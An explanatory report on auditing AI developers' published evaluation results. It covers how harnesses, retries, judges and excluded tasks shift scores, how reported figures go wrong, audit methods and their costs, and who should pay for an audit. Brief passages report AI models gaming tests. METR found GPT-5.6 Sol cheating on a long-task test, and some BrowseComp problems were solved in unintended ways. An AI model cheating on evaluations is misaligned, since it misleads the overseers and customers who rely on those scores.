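# Auditing the evaluation results that AI developers report, and deciding who pays

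## What evaluation data do developers report, and what does auditing it mean?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) models test them before release and publish many of the results. The tests measure, for example, how often a model fixes a software bug, answers a physics question correctly or refuses to help with a cyberattack. Developers do most of this testing themselves. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations of Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in-house, according to the models' *System Card* (2026). Anyone who doubts a published figure has to take the developer's word for it or arrange an audit, which is a check by someone independent of the developer who has access to whatever the check needs. One way to decide who pays for an audit is to charge the developer if it confirms an error and someone else if it does not, a rule that comes mainly from other industries.

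### Reading a single result

Researchers typically evaluate an AI model by giving it a series of questions or scenarios and analyzing its responses, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Some evaluations measure what a model can do, while others test for behavior its developers do not want. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, so researchers can give many models the same test.

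Suppose a developer announces that its new model solved 350 of the 500 programming tasks in a benchmark, or 70%. From that score alone, a customer can learn little about what to expect from the model, and an auditor cannot tell what to repeat.

An auditor first needs to know which model the developer tested, because one set of weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine a model's output) can be sold in several forms. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has extra safeguards that block some work in biology and cybersecurity. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks in command-line environments, Anthropic measured 60.9% for Mythos and 55.8% for Fable. A skeptic who tried to reproduce the Mythos score on the publicly available Fable could come up five points short even if nobody had misreported anything. In its launch post for the rival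 model *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI similarly warns that it tested the model in its research environment or through its programming interface, where output may differ slightly from ChatGPT's.

The harness, which is the software, tools and instructions through which the tester runs the model, matters at least as much. On Chartography, a test of reading specialized charts, Fable 5.1 scored 42.6% without tools and 86.2% when Anthropic gave it a place to run code and a tool for cropping images. Smaller differences in the harness can matter when two scores are close. FrontierCode, a coding benchmark, fails any solution that changes files outside the task's scope. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced such changes in Fable 5.1, but reported the model's score of 63.6% without that instruction. OpenAI ran Astra with a message telling it, among other things, to avoid unrelated cleanup,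 and reported 64.5%. OpenAI disclosed the message in a footnote and added that it had not optimized the wording for the test. Its table shows Astra 0.9 points ahead, but the two models were run with different instructions.

A score also depends on how many attempts the model gets. The invented 70% could mean that the model solved 350 tasks on its first try, or that it solved 350 at least once in four tries. OpenAI gave both figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what a program does without seeing its source code. Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% and 68.7%. A reader cannot calculate one figure from the other. If Sol had an independent 55.9% chance of solving each task on each try, it would solve 1 − 0.441⁴, or about 96%, within four tries. The real figure is far lower because a model tends to fail the same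 tasks repeatedly. Limits on each attempt also affect the score. Sol scored 5.5% on a set of recent software vulnerabilities under the benchmark's cap of 300 turns, and 11.5% in a run that hit fewer limits.

Scores also depend on how answers are graded. Some benchmarks use automatic tests, and others use a second AI model as a judge. DRACO, a benchmark of research questions, originally used Google's Gemini 3 Pro as its main judge. That model is no longer available, so Anthropic used one of its own models, and cautioned that the choice of judge can shift scores by 10 to 25 points without changing the ranking of systems. An auditor working a year after publication may be unable to repeat the original scoring.

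Finally, a reader needs to know which tasks the developer left out. There can be good reasons to exclude tasks. In ProgramBench, a model has to rebuild 200 programs, and Anthropic excluded 34 of them because the original programs scored below 0.9 on the hidden tests. But exclusions can also raise the score when the model's performance hasn't changed. If the developer in the invented example dropped 50 tasks that its model failed, the reported score would rise from 70% to 78% (350 out of 450).

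Evaluation data means test results and the settings, logs and scoring needed to interpret them. A reported result is one that a developer states about its own model.

### Where the results appear and who relies on them

The fullest source of evaluation results is usually the system card, a document that a developer publishes with a new model. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Launch posts give selected scores for a wider audience, often with the test conditions in footnotes. Results also appear in company blogs, in benchmark papers and on leaderboards, which are public rankings that benchmark owners and others maintain. Some publication is now legally required. For example, California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires developers to publish a transparency report with a new frontier model.

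These documents change after release, so an auditor has to settle which version of a claim to examine. Anthropic corrected its *System Card* (2026) for the earlier Claude Fable 5 two days after publication, changing the effort level given for the model's best run on one benchmark and the model's name on several figures. OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) six days after publication to clarify how its alignment tests worked and expand on their limitations.

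Both companies' documents give many of the details described above, but the wider record is much thinner. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 published results for 5,816 models and looked for the few settings needed for a minimal re-run, such as the maximum length of the output and the "temperature," which controls how random the output is. At least one was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark with entries from both the developer and an outside party, the outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' entries contained none. The figure for developers may be somewhat too low, since a setting mentioned only in the prose of a long document could easily be left out of a structured database, but a setting that is hard to find is still not much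 help to somebody trying to repeat a test.

Reuel and colleagues also found that only one party had reported a result for 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, so most published scores have no second score to compare against. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their scores diverged by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 94 of 181 cases. The organizations often used different setups, and the threshold doesn't account for random variation, so a divergence doesn't necessarily mean that a score is wrong.

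Many people depend on these numbers anyway. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) observes that policymakers and ordinary users tend to rely on what developers disclose instead of running their own tests, partly because reading a result requires no computing power. It also notes that the European Union's AI Act uses benchmarks to help identify models that pose systemic risk. Investors and insurers have an interest in the same information. Rivals use it too. Anthropic generally takes its figures for other companies' models from those companies' publications or from public leaderboards, and OpenAI's launch table for Astra includes scores for Claude models. As a result, one model can have two published scores. Anthropic measured Claude Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while OpenAI's table lists 44.5%, the same as the public leaderboard. Anthropic attributes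 the difference to noise.

### Checking a claim, testing a model, assessing a company

People use the word "audit" for several different jobs. An auditor who wants to check the developer's 70% claim can obtain the same model version, harness and 500 tasks, and see whether the model again solves about 350 of them. This is called a re-run. Another tester might write 300 new tasks and find that the model solves 55% of them. A customer might well learn more from that result, but it would not contradict the developer, whose claim covered only the original 500. Someone who wants to know whether the company would really hold back a dangerous model would read internal policies and interview staff, and might never look at the benchmark score.

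*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines verification as confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation as any activity that measures or analyzes the properties of AI systems or of the organizations that run them. It uses "assessment" for either or both. The paper proposes a broad form of "frontier AI auditing" that combines verifying a company's safety and security claims with evaluating its systems and practices, including its information security and how it makes safety decisions.

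Auditing a reported result is a much smaller job, and the only one that fits a cost rule tied to errors, because such a rule needs a statement that can turn out to be false. A new evaluation has no earlier figure to contradict, and a review of a company's safety culture ends in a judgment on which reasonable experts could differ. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration made a similar distinction in *Independent Evaluations* (2024), under which an audit meant to validate claims need only check whether a system's processes, controls and performance are "as claimed".

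Brundage and colleagues describe current third-party work as mainly assessment rather than verification, partly because companies' safety claims are often too vague to verify. Benchmark scores seem to be an exception, since a score like "350 of 500" is specific enough to verify if the developer has also said how it obtained the score.

In November 2026, OpenAI made agreements with four outside organizations for safety work that does not include re-running its published scores. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, METR will assess alignment and monitoring, and Goodfire will analyze models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is the closest of the four to checking reported results.

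### Who does the checking

An internal check is one done by the developer's own staff, who know the systems and can see everything. In 2024 NTIA judged internal evaluations more mature than independent ones, but NTIA also warned that companies may be more forgiving of themselves than an outsider would be. A second team inside the company can catch a mislabeled chart but is less well placed to tell the public that the headline number is too high.

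A hired contractor works outside the company but on terms the company has accepted, and those terms can determine what the contractor can find. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo and will choose which employees Apollo's assessors may speak to. OpenAI describes the assessors' access as deep and says it can include source code and evaluation data. Both accounts could be accurate, since a company can give assessors deep access to some material and still control access to the rest. Limited time can also restrict an evaluation. NPR reported that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days to evaluate Astra before release and got four. Under a standard that several evaluators have adopted, 20 or more are often necessary.

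An audit requires an independent party, meaning one that answers to neither side for its conclusions. The developer must not be able to limit the check to favorable questions or block the result. Taking no fee from the developer does not guarantee this independence. METR says that it accepts no payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that its work with unreleased models and its free use of the companies' products give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Published reports often give readers too little information to judge an evaluator's independence. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports by developers and outside bodies from 0 to 2 on how fully they covered various topics. The average was 0.35 for the evaluators' access and resources, and 0.15 for how the evaluators were chosen and paid.

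Independent checking has official support in principle. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) organizes its advice to the state around the motto "trust but verify," pairing published information with ways to verify safety claims independently. This advice leaves open who should pay for the verification.

### Who pays

Suppose a hospital is considering buying the model with the 70% score and asks for an audit. The hospital is then the challenger, though a rival company, a researcher or a public authority could also be one. Under a requester-pays rule, the hospital pays for the audit regardless of the result, and under a developer-pays rule, the developer does. Under a conditional cost rule, the developer pays if the audit confirms an error, and otherwise the hospital or a public body pays. A confirmed error is a discrepancy that is too large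 to dismiss as noise and that still stands after the developer has had a chance to answer.

The conditional rule, under which who pays depends on what the auditor finds, has been used mainly outside AI. In royalty accounting, for example, a company that has underreported its sales may have to pay for the accountant who found the shortfall. The rule has rarely come up in discussions of AI audits. Brundage and colleagues report that philanthropy and payments from AI companies generally fund AI assessment organizations today. They list alternatives in which the money would come from insurers, business customers in high-stakes sectors, pools that regulators administer, or a levy on the whole industry. They don't recommend any of these yet because there is too little evidence, and their list does not include the conditional rule.

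## How do reported results turn out to be wrong?

Under a conditional cost rule, it matters what went wrong. The invented developer whose model solved 350 of 500 tasks might have miscounted, or it might have run the test ten times and published the best run. It might also have done everything properly on a benchmark with a faulty answer key. Any of these would mislead a customer, but the developer could have prevented only the first two.

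| What goes wrong | Does the developer control it? | Where the fault lies |
|---|---|---|
| Clerical or scoring mistake | Yes | The report |
| Undisclosed settings | Yes | The report, which omits something the score depends on |
| Publishing the best of many runs | Yes | The report, if it presents the best run as typical |
| Testing a different model from the one released | Yes | The report, unless it identifies the version |
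| Test questions in the training data | Partly: it filters the data, but public questions spread widely | Mostly the test |
| Wrong answers or broken tasks in the benchmark | Rarely | The test |

### Mistakes in counting and scoring

Most of the clerical and scoring errors that developers have corrected themselves are tiny. In the changelog of its system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the model's best single-agent score on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, from 83.97% to 83.73% because a better cheating detector had found three more problems that the model solved in unintended ways. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the detector flagged nine more such problems, and Anthropic lowered the score from 74.72% to 74.01%.

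In both of those cases, Anthropic marked the flagged answers wrong. For a second version of the test, in which several copies of the model work together, it removed the leaks and reran the flagged problems. Opus still solved 8 of 11 and Sonnet 5 of 11. So even when everyone agrees that a score contains an error, the corrected score depends on the method used to correct it.

A developer can also report a test's settings incorrectly even when the score is right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 card first said that one test had a limit of one million tokens (the units of text a model processes), and Anthropic later changed this to no limit. An outsider who followed the original description would have run a different test.

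OpenAI made larger changes to the results in its launch post for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (Forlini, 2026) compares archived copies of the post. The first copy gave Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, as 4.2%. About three hours later it was 2%, and by the following evening it was back at 4.2%. The rate for the older GPT-5.6 Sol went from 12.2% to 9.4% and back. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations have noise of a few percentage points, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance.

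That reply is less reassuring for a hallucination rate than for a typical benchmark score. A two-point difference hardly matters to a score of 80%, but it cuts a hallucination rate of 4.2% roughly in half. OpenAI's return to the original figure suggests that the 2% was the mistake, though nobody outside the company can check. Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, told Forlini that Astra's system card doesn't even give the number of test items.

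Some of the changes concerned other companies' models. On FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, OpenAI's figure for Anthropic's Fable 5.1 went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%. *The novelty exposed* (2026) found that 22 of 40 technical reports on open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) copied some or all of their comparison scores from other reports. A cost rule that covers only what developers state about their own models would miss errors in the scores they report for rivals' models, although those rivals would have an obvious reason to challenge them.

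### Settings that change the score

Undisclosed settings are harder to classify, because the number may be accurate for the test the developer ran. Astra's launch is again the clearest example. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of unfamiliar, game-like environments that scores a model on how few actions it needs compared with a human. OpenAI announced in its launch post that Astra had saturated the benchmark with a score of 99.9%. The same model scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

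ARC Prize, the organization that built the benchmark, produced both numbers and published them on launch day. The standard harness gives every model the same minimal interface. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the other harness gave Astra a place to write and run its own code.

OpenAI reasonably argues that standard harnesses can understate what a model does in practice. It reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 tasks rose from 13.3% to 38.3% with two settings that OpenAI already uses in its products, which preserve the model's earlier reasoning and condense long histories. A customer who will use the model with those settings may care more about the second figure. But a reader who sees 99.9% beside another model's score under the standard harness will draw the wrong conclusion about both models, so any error is in what the report leaves the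 reader to assume.

The computer scientist Ehud Reiter (2025) takes a harsher view of an earlier case, in which Alejandro Cuadron ran OpenAI's o1 on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and got much lower scores than OpenAI had reported. Reiter thinks OpenAI gamed the benchmark by changing the test setup in a way that was perhaps justifiable but made comparison with other systems meaningless.

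Outside evaluators can also use the wrong settings. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body within the US government, evaluated GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt published by Z.ai that tells the model how to lay out its answer. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). An auditor who missed the prompt would have found a gap of that size between their scores and Z.ai's, and might have blamed Z.ai for it.

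Scoring rules can matter more than any of this. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task (measured by how long it takes a human) that the model completes half the time. METR detected more cheating from Sol than from any other public model it had tested with the same harness. Counting the cheating attempts as failures gave a horizon of 11.3 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, beyond the range in which METR considers its test reliable (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*). People use time horizons to judge how much a model could do without supervision, so this is a safety result as well as a capability result. A developer and an auditor could publish these two very different figures without either having miscounted.

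### Picking the best result

Scores vary a little from run to run, so a developer can run a test many times and publish a lucky score. Suppose the invented model's true average is 70% and its score varies between runs with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will average about 71.5%. An auditor who runs the test once will probably get a lower score, even though the published run really took place. Reuel and Hardy described re-running tests under different conditions as an easy way to raise scores before a launch. There is no proof that OpenAI did this with Astra, but OpenAI stated in its launch post that scores are the maximum at any effort level, so readers at least know that it chose the best setting.

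A developer can also test several models and report only the best scores. Chatbot Arena, also called LMArena, is a leaderboard on which people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. Singh and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that a handful of companies could test several private variants there, 27 in one company's case, and publish only the scores they liked. A score chosen this way would partly reflect luck and partly reflect which variant voters happened to like, and the public could not know how many other variants had been tested.

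The choice of benchmarks can make a model look more capable than it is, even when every reported score is correct. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model. By DeepSeek's own data, V4 was about as capable as American models released two months earlier. CAISI (2026) put it about eight months behind the frontier, yet had reproduced DeepSeek's reported score on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

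The difference came largely from which tests each side used. On GPQA Diamond, CAISI measured V4 at 90% and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 at 91%. On PortBench, a private programming test that DeepSeek had not reported, V4 scored 44% and Opus 60%. An audit that checked DeepSeek's reported results one by one might therefore have found no errors. CAISI's figure also deserves caution, because CAISI works for a government that is competing with China and outsiders can't inspect its private tests. But it committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, which rules out the most obvious way of tilting them.

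### Testing a different model

In December 2024, OpenAI demonstrated a model called o3 and indicated that it could solve over 25% of the FrontierMath benchmark. When the company released o3 the following April, Epoch AI, the research institute that created the benchmark, measured about 10% (Gülen, 2025, *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*).

There were at least two reasons for the gap. Epoch had used a newer set of 290 problems and thought OpenAI might have used an older set of 180. The model had also changed. ARC Prize, which had tested the December version, said every version on sale used less computing power than that one. According to a news report that BusinessGhana republished, OpenAI employee Wenda Zhou said the company had optimized the released model for speed and real-world use, so its benchmark results might differ. The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 is less AGI than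 originally measured* reported a similar decline on ARC Prize's reasoning tests.

The new problems probably do not explain the whole drop in score. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the newer set of 290 contained all the old problems, those 45 answers alone would give a score of 15.5%, well above the 10% that Epoch found.

A similar gap can have a different cause. OpenAI reported that the smaller o3-mini solved over 32% of FrontierMath, while Epoch got 11%. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* points to differences in how the two prompted the model and what tools they gave it. An auditor with only the two pairs of numbers could not tell which gap came from a changed model and which from a changed harness.

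In the best-known dispute of this kind, Meta submitted a specially tuned version of Llama 4 to LMArena in 2025 and released a different one. The blog post *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026) argues that a leaderboard score is meaningful only if the tested model is the one released, though it does not call Meta's conduct fraud in the strictest sense. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores. Forlini reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results.

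For safety results, a developer can be right to test a version of its model other than the one customers use. A developer that wants to know whether its model could help someone build a weapon may test it with its refusals removed, since an attacker might find a way around them. A customer who wants to know how the product will respond needs the result with safeguards on. *Mind the Mitigation Gap* found that companies often reported only one of these two results. Anthropic reported dangerous capabilities for "low-refusal" versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 without the corresponding results for the safeguarded models, and Google reported only safeguarded results for Gemini 1.5.

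Reporting the highest score can also be the cautious choice when a test measures dangerous capabilities. Anthropic explains that many of the dangerous-capability results in the Opus 4.6 card come from whichever training snapshot scored highest. An auditor who tested the released model might well get a lower score, but that would mean the published figure overstated the danger. Before treating a gap as a sign of misreporting, an auditor has to know whether a higher or lower score would make the developer look better.

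Models also change after release. OpenAI says in its GPT-5.6 system card that its figures for older models come from the latest versions of those models and may differ slightly from the figures it published at launch. An auditor who checks an old safety result against the current product may be testing a different version of the model.

### Faults in the test itself

A model whose training data included the test questions can repeat the answers without being able to solve similar problems. Researchers call this contamination. Re-running the test does not reveal it, because the model can repeat the answers just as well the second time.

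One way to detect contamination is to write new questions of the same kind and difficulty and check whether scores fall. GSM1k did this for a popular test of school arithmetic, and accuracy fell by up to 13% for the worst-affected families of models, according to a summary in *Why the Leaderboard Lies*. Another method is to search the training data for passages that match the test, but *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025) points out that outsiders usually know only part of what a developer trained on. Deliberately training on test questions is cheating, but a developer can also pick them up from a website by accident and publish a score that is numerically correct. It is very hard for outsiders to tell which happened.

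The benchmark can also be wrong. In June 2026, Epoch AI released a second version of FrontierMath after its own audit found errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones. Scores rose across the board, but the ranking of models stayed much the same.

So developers had been publishing scores that were too low, though their testing was not at fault. An auditor who compared an old score with a new run on the corrected problems would find a gap even if the developer had reported its score honestly. Some benchmark owners, however, have ties to developers. OpenAI commissioned the 300 problems at the core of FrontierMath, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* acknowledged after complaints that Epoch AI had not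 explained the relationship clearly enough.

### How large the gaps are on average

These cases attracted attention because the gaps were large or embarrassing. Two studies have compared reported and independent scores more systematically and reached different conclusions.

Epoch AI compared the GPQA Diamond scores reported by eight developers with its own, using the best model it had tested from each developer. The models were released between 2023 and 2025, and none of the differences was statistically significant. For GPT-5, for example, the reported score was 85.7% and Epoch's was 84.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick, from the model family that caused the LMArena dispute, the scores were 69.8% and 67%, respectively.

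Epoch's measurements had standard errors of 2 to 3.2 points, so a gap would have needed to be roughly 4 to 6 points to be statistically significant. Excluding Mistral's model, for which Epoch had to use another organization's score, six of the seven reported scores were higher than Epoch's, and the seven were 1.1 points higher on average. That could easily be noise. The study is good evidence against large exaggerations on this benchmark, but it can't rule out small, consistent ones.

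SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026), a project by the research fellow Sam Donahue, compared 194 pairs of developer-reported and third-party scores across 15 benchmarks. The developers' scores were 5.0 percentage points higher on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.51 to 6.55. The gap did not differ significantly between American and Chinese developers.

To get the larger sample, Donahue used language models to decide whether differently named entries referred to the same model and benchmark, and whether two tests had used the same setup when the details were missing. Reuel and colleagues found at least one basic setting missing for nearly all published results, so the language models must often have had little information to judge by. Differences in settings therefore probably account for some of the 5 points. Donahue's own review of the method found 27 problems, which SPAR's *How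 We Built This* acknowledges. The same page oddly presents a pair with a gap of 0.2 points as typical of the average. For these reasons, the direction of the result seems more trustworthy than its size.

A third comparison, LLM Stats' *Coding claims vs hard evidence*, found a strong relationship between reported and independent evidence for 49 coding models. This supports the accuracy of the reported scores less than it seems to, because the relationship could be perfect even if every developer had added five points to its score.

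None of these studies gives the share of reported results that are wrong, because outsiders don't choose what to test at random. They favor famous models and popular benchmarks. Developers know this, and may be more careful with a GPQA score that several groups will check than with an internal test that nobody else can run. But outsiders may also test scores that already look suspicious, which would make errors seem more common than they are. Even on MMLU-Pro, a well-known, broad test of knowledge and reasoning, only 12 of the 401 models for which Reuel and colleagues found results had scores from both the developer and an outside party.

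Safety results overlap even less, and sometimes there is nothing to compare. CAISI noted that Z.ai published no results for GLM-5.2 on cyberattack capabilities, resistance to hijacking or safeguards. CAISI then gave the model ten tasks that involved building software exploits, and it refused none of them. This is worrying, but it doesn't contradict any number Z.ai had reported, so a conditional cost rule would not apply. The rule could even give developers a reason to publish less.

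### Standard tests as an alternative

Some of these disputes would disappear if one body tested every AI model in the same way. A precedent is Euro NCAP, which has crash-tested new cars under common protocols since 1997. Manufacturers advertise its ratings even though taking part is voluntary. In AI, ARC Prize certifies scores on hidden test data, and a panel of academics audits the process. Five AI developers sponsor its work on ARC-AGI-3.

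Common testing would deal with undisclosed settings and selective runs, and hidden questions would make contamination less likely. It would not settle which harness is fair, which was the real disagreement over Astra's 99.9% and 62.7% results. It also would not cover the many internal tests that developers design for their own models, including the hallucination test whose result OpenAI changed twice in about a day.

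## How does an auditor check a reported result?

Suppose the hospital doubts that the model solved 350 of the 500 tasks and asks for an audit. It usually makes sense for the auditor to start with the cheapest check and go on to a more expensive one only if the result is still in doubt. Running all 500 tasks again is usually a poor first step. If the second run gives 66% instead of 70%, the auditor still won't know whether the developer miscounted, used different settings or had a lucky run. An afternoon spent reading the developer's files might have revealed a miscount.

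### Comparing the report with the developer's records

The auditor first asks for the logs of the run behind the published score and compares them with the system card and the launch post. Good logs show which model the developer ran, when, on which tasks and with which settings. Companies have for years submitted such records to MLPerf, a family of benchmarks that measure how fast computer systems train and run AI models. According to *MLPerf Training Benchmark* (2019), each submission includes a description of the hardware and software, the code for repeating the run, and log files with time stamps and the chosen settings.

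Reading the logs catches mistyped scores, mislabeled charts and wrongly described settings, such as the token limit that Anthropic had to correct in its Opus 4.8 card. It can also reveal that a developer left out tasks without saying so. For example, if the log lists 500 tasks but the published percentage is out of 450, the developer dropped 50. The auditor doesn't need access to the model. The main requirement is staff time, and the amount depends mostly on how tidy the records are.

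This check relies on records that the developer wrote, so a match between the log and the system card shows only that someone copied the number correctly. The two will still match if a bug in the scoring program produced a wrong score or if somebody edited the log.

Some records may not exist. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (2026), a study of public rankings of AI agents, treated missing evidence as unknown and did not count it for or against anyone. That seems fair to a developer that merely kept poor files, but under a conditional cost rule it would also reward that developer, since an auditor can hardly confirm an error in a run that left no records. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to count a company's refusal of access against it unless the company gives adequate justification, as financial auditors do. If developers had a duty to keep logs for a fixed period,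 auditors could treat lost files the same way.

### Recomputing the score from stored outputs

If the developer kept the model's answers, the auditor can grade them again without running the model. Suppose the developer's scoring program counted 12 crashed programs as solved. The log and the launch post would both give 350, but regrading would give 338, or 67.6%. The auditor can also apply a different scoring rule to the same answers. For example, anyone with METR's records could calculate both of its time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol.

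To check a reported result, an auditor needs the complete outputs, the answer key and the grading instructions. The files can be very large. Under MLPerf's submission rules as of May 2024, companies could upload shortened versions of some output logs but had to keep the originals in case reviewers asked for them.

Grading costs almost nothing when an ordinary program can do it. When the judge is another AI model, the auditor has to pay to run it, but one run may be enough. In early experiments for *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), a test of how well models operate a computer, a standard measure of the AI judges' accuracy varied by no more than 0.6% across three runs. Switching to a different judge is much riskier, as Anthropic warned about DRACO. If the original judge is no longer available, its stored verdicts may be the best evidence left.

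An auditor who only recomputes a score from the answers provided can't tell whether those answers came from a different model, or whether the developer discarded nine worse runs.

### Re-running the test

Next, the auditor re-runs evaluations. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, calls this "replication testing". Assessors sometimes repeat a whole set of evaluations, but more often they repeat only those with results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a threshold for action. According to the Forum, replication often reveals mistakes in how the developer implemented a test, or shows that small changes to the prompt affect the score.

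Re-running a test can reveal undisclosed settings and scores that do not recur, but not contamination or a faulty answer key. It is also weak evidence of whether a score was due to luck, unless the auditor repeats the test several times and has decided how much variation to accept as noise.

The auditor needs the exact prompts, tools, limits and scoring instructions, plus a model that is identical or nearly identical to the original. The Forum admits that these are often difficult to get. Usually only the developer can supply what is missing, which gives it a chance to influence the result. Database benchmarking has stricter rules. Under *The LDBC Financial Benchmark* (2023), the auditor performs the run, typically with administrator access to the company's machines, and can log in remotely. The published report must list and justify every setting that differs from the default, and the auditor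 signs a letter vouching for the results.

The fees for running the model vary widely:

- **Software bugs.** One pass through SWE-bench Verified costs several hundred dollars, according to *EarlyEval* (2026). A related benchmark with images, SWE-bench Multimodal, cost more than $2,200 for the most expensive model.
- **Operating a computer.** *OSWorld-Pro* puts a run of the original OSWorld benchmark at up to thousands of dollars per model, and suggests this is partly why its creators ran each model only once.
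- **Speeding up AI software.** A set of 12 runs costs an outside researcher roughly $70 to $1,650, depending on the model, according to *InferenceBench* (2026).
- **Mixed agent tasks.** *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) gives a total of about $46,000 for 242 runs on a public leaderboard, which works out at $190 per run.

The harness can affect the price of running an evaluation as much as the model does. *EvoMaster* (2026) compared four harnesses with GPT-5.4. On PostTrainBench, the average cost per task was $31.58 with one harness and $4.85 with another. An auditor who has to reproduce a developer's result can't switch to a cheaper harness, because that might change the score.

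These sums are trivial for a rival developer and probably bearable for a hospital, even if the auditor repeats the test ten times. They are a bigger obstacle for academics. *The Price of Progress* (2025) argues that the cost of newer benchmarks already keeps many independent researchers from running them. The figures also leave out most of what an auditor would charge for, such as the days it can take to get someone else's harness working.

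*EarlyEval* describes a way to make evaluations cheaper by predicting whether an agent will succeed and stopping the run early. This is useful for a developer comparing prototypes, but if the result decides who pays a large bill, the auditor should probably let the agent finish.

### Making sure it is the same model

A re-run proves little if the auditor has tested the wrong model, as the disputes over o3 and Llama 4 showed. For an open-weight model, the auditor can check that it has the right one by comparing cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a standard formula computes from a file. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing even one character gives a different one. If the developer recorded the hash of the weights when it ran the test, the auditor can compute the hash of the weights it downloaded and see whether the two match.

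With a closed model, the auditor sees only a product name and an interface, and the developer may change the system behind them. The developer could let the auditor compute the model file's hash on the developer's premises, but the auditor would still have to confirm that the model answering the questions was loaded from the file with the right hash. Brundage and colleagues propose using statistical "model signatures" to check whether an audited model is the one the company has deployed. Such a signature could use the probabilities that a model assigns to possible next words after a fixed set of prompts. To check an old score, however, the auditor needs a signature that somebody recorded at the time of the original test.

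The record has to identify the safeguards and the harness as well as the weights. Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, have different safeguards, but their weights would have the same hash.

### Testing with fresh questions

To find out whether a model has memorized a test, the auditor needs questions that the developer has not seen. A recent audit of computer code shows how much new tests can reveal. *Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) examined the top five entries in each of four rounds of a contest for fast matrix calculations on graphics chips. All 20 had passed the contest's own tests, but 18 failed on further inputs. Some of these inputs were special threshold cases, so the programs might fail less often in ordinary use, but passing the official tests was clearly weak evidence that they worked in general.

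Writing new tasks is expensive because it takes experts, and the new test has to be as hard as the old one. A new test also creates a problem for a cost rule, because a lower score on new tasks does not contradict a claim about the original 500. It could confirm an error only if the developer had claimed something broader, such as that its model fixes 70% of real software bugs.

The auditor can sometimes look for contamination with less work. *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* took 20 tasks from a small version of SWE-bench Verified, wrote two search queries for each and checked whether the top ten web results led to the solutions. It ordered the tasks by hash, so that nobody could steer the selection towards suspicious ones, and fixed the queries before searching. A hit counted only as a lead until a researcher had reviewed the original source. This precaution is sensible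 because finding an answer online does not prove that the model saw it.

Hidden test questions also help, but someone has to check their quality. Under one procedure in *TRUCE* (2024), the auditor picks questions at random, and the benchmark's owner reveals only those questions and their answers. The procedure assumes that the owner isn't trying to fool the auditor.

Auditors can also use AI to look for faults in the test itself. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 reviewed 34,285 benchmark tasks. Every finding cites the relevant file and lines so that others can contest it. Reasonable auditors will still disagree about borderline cases, according to the paper.

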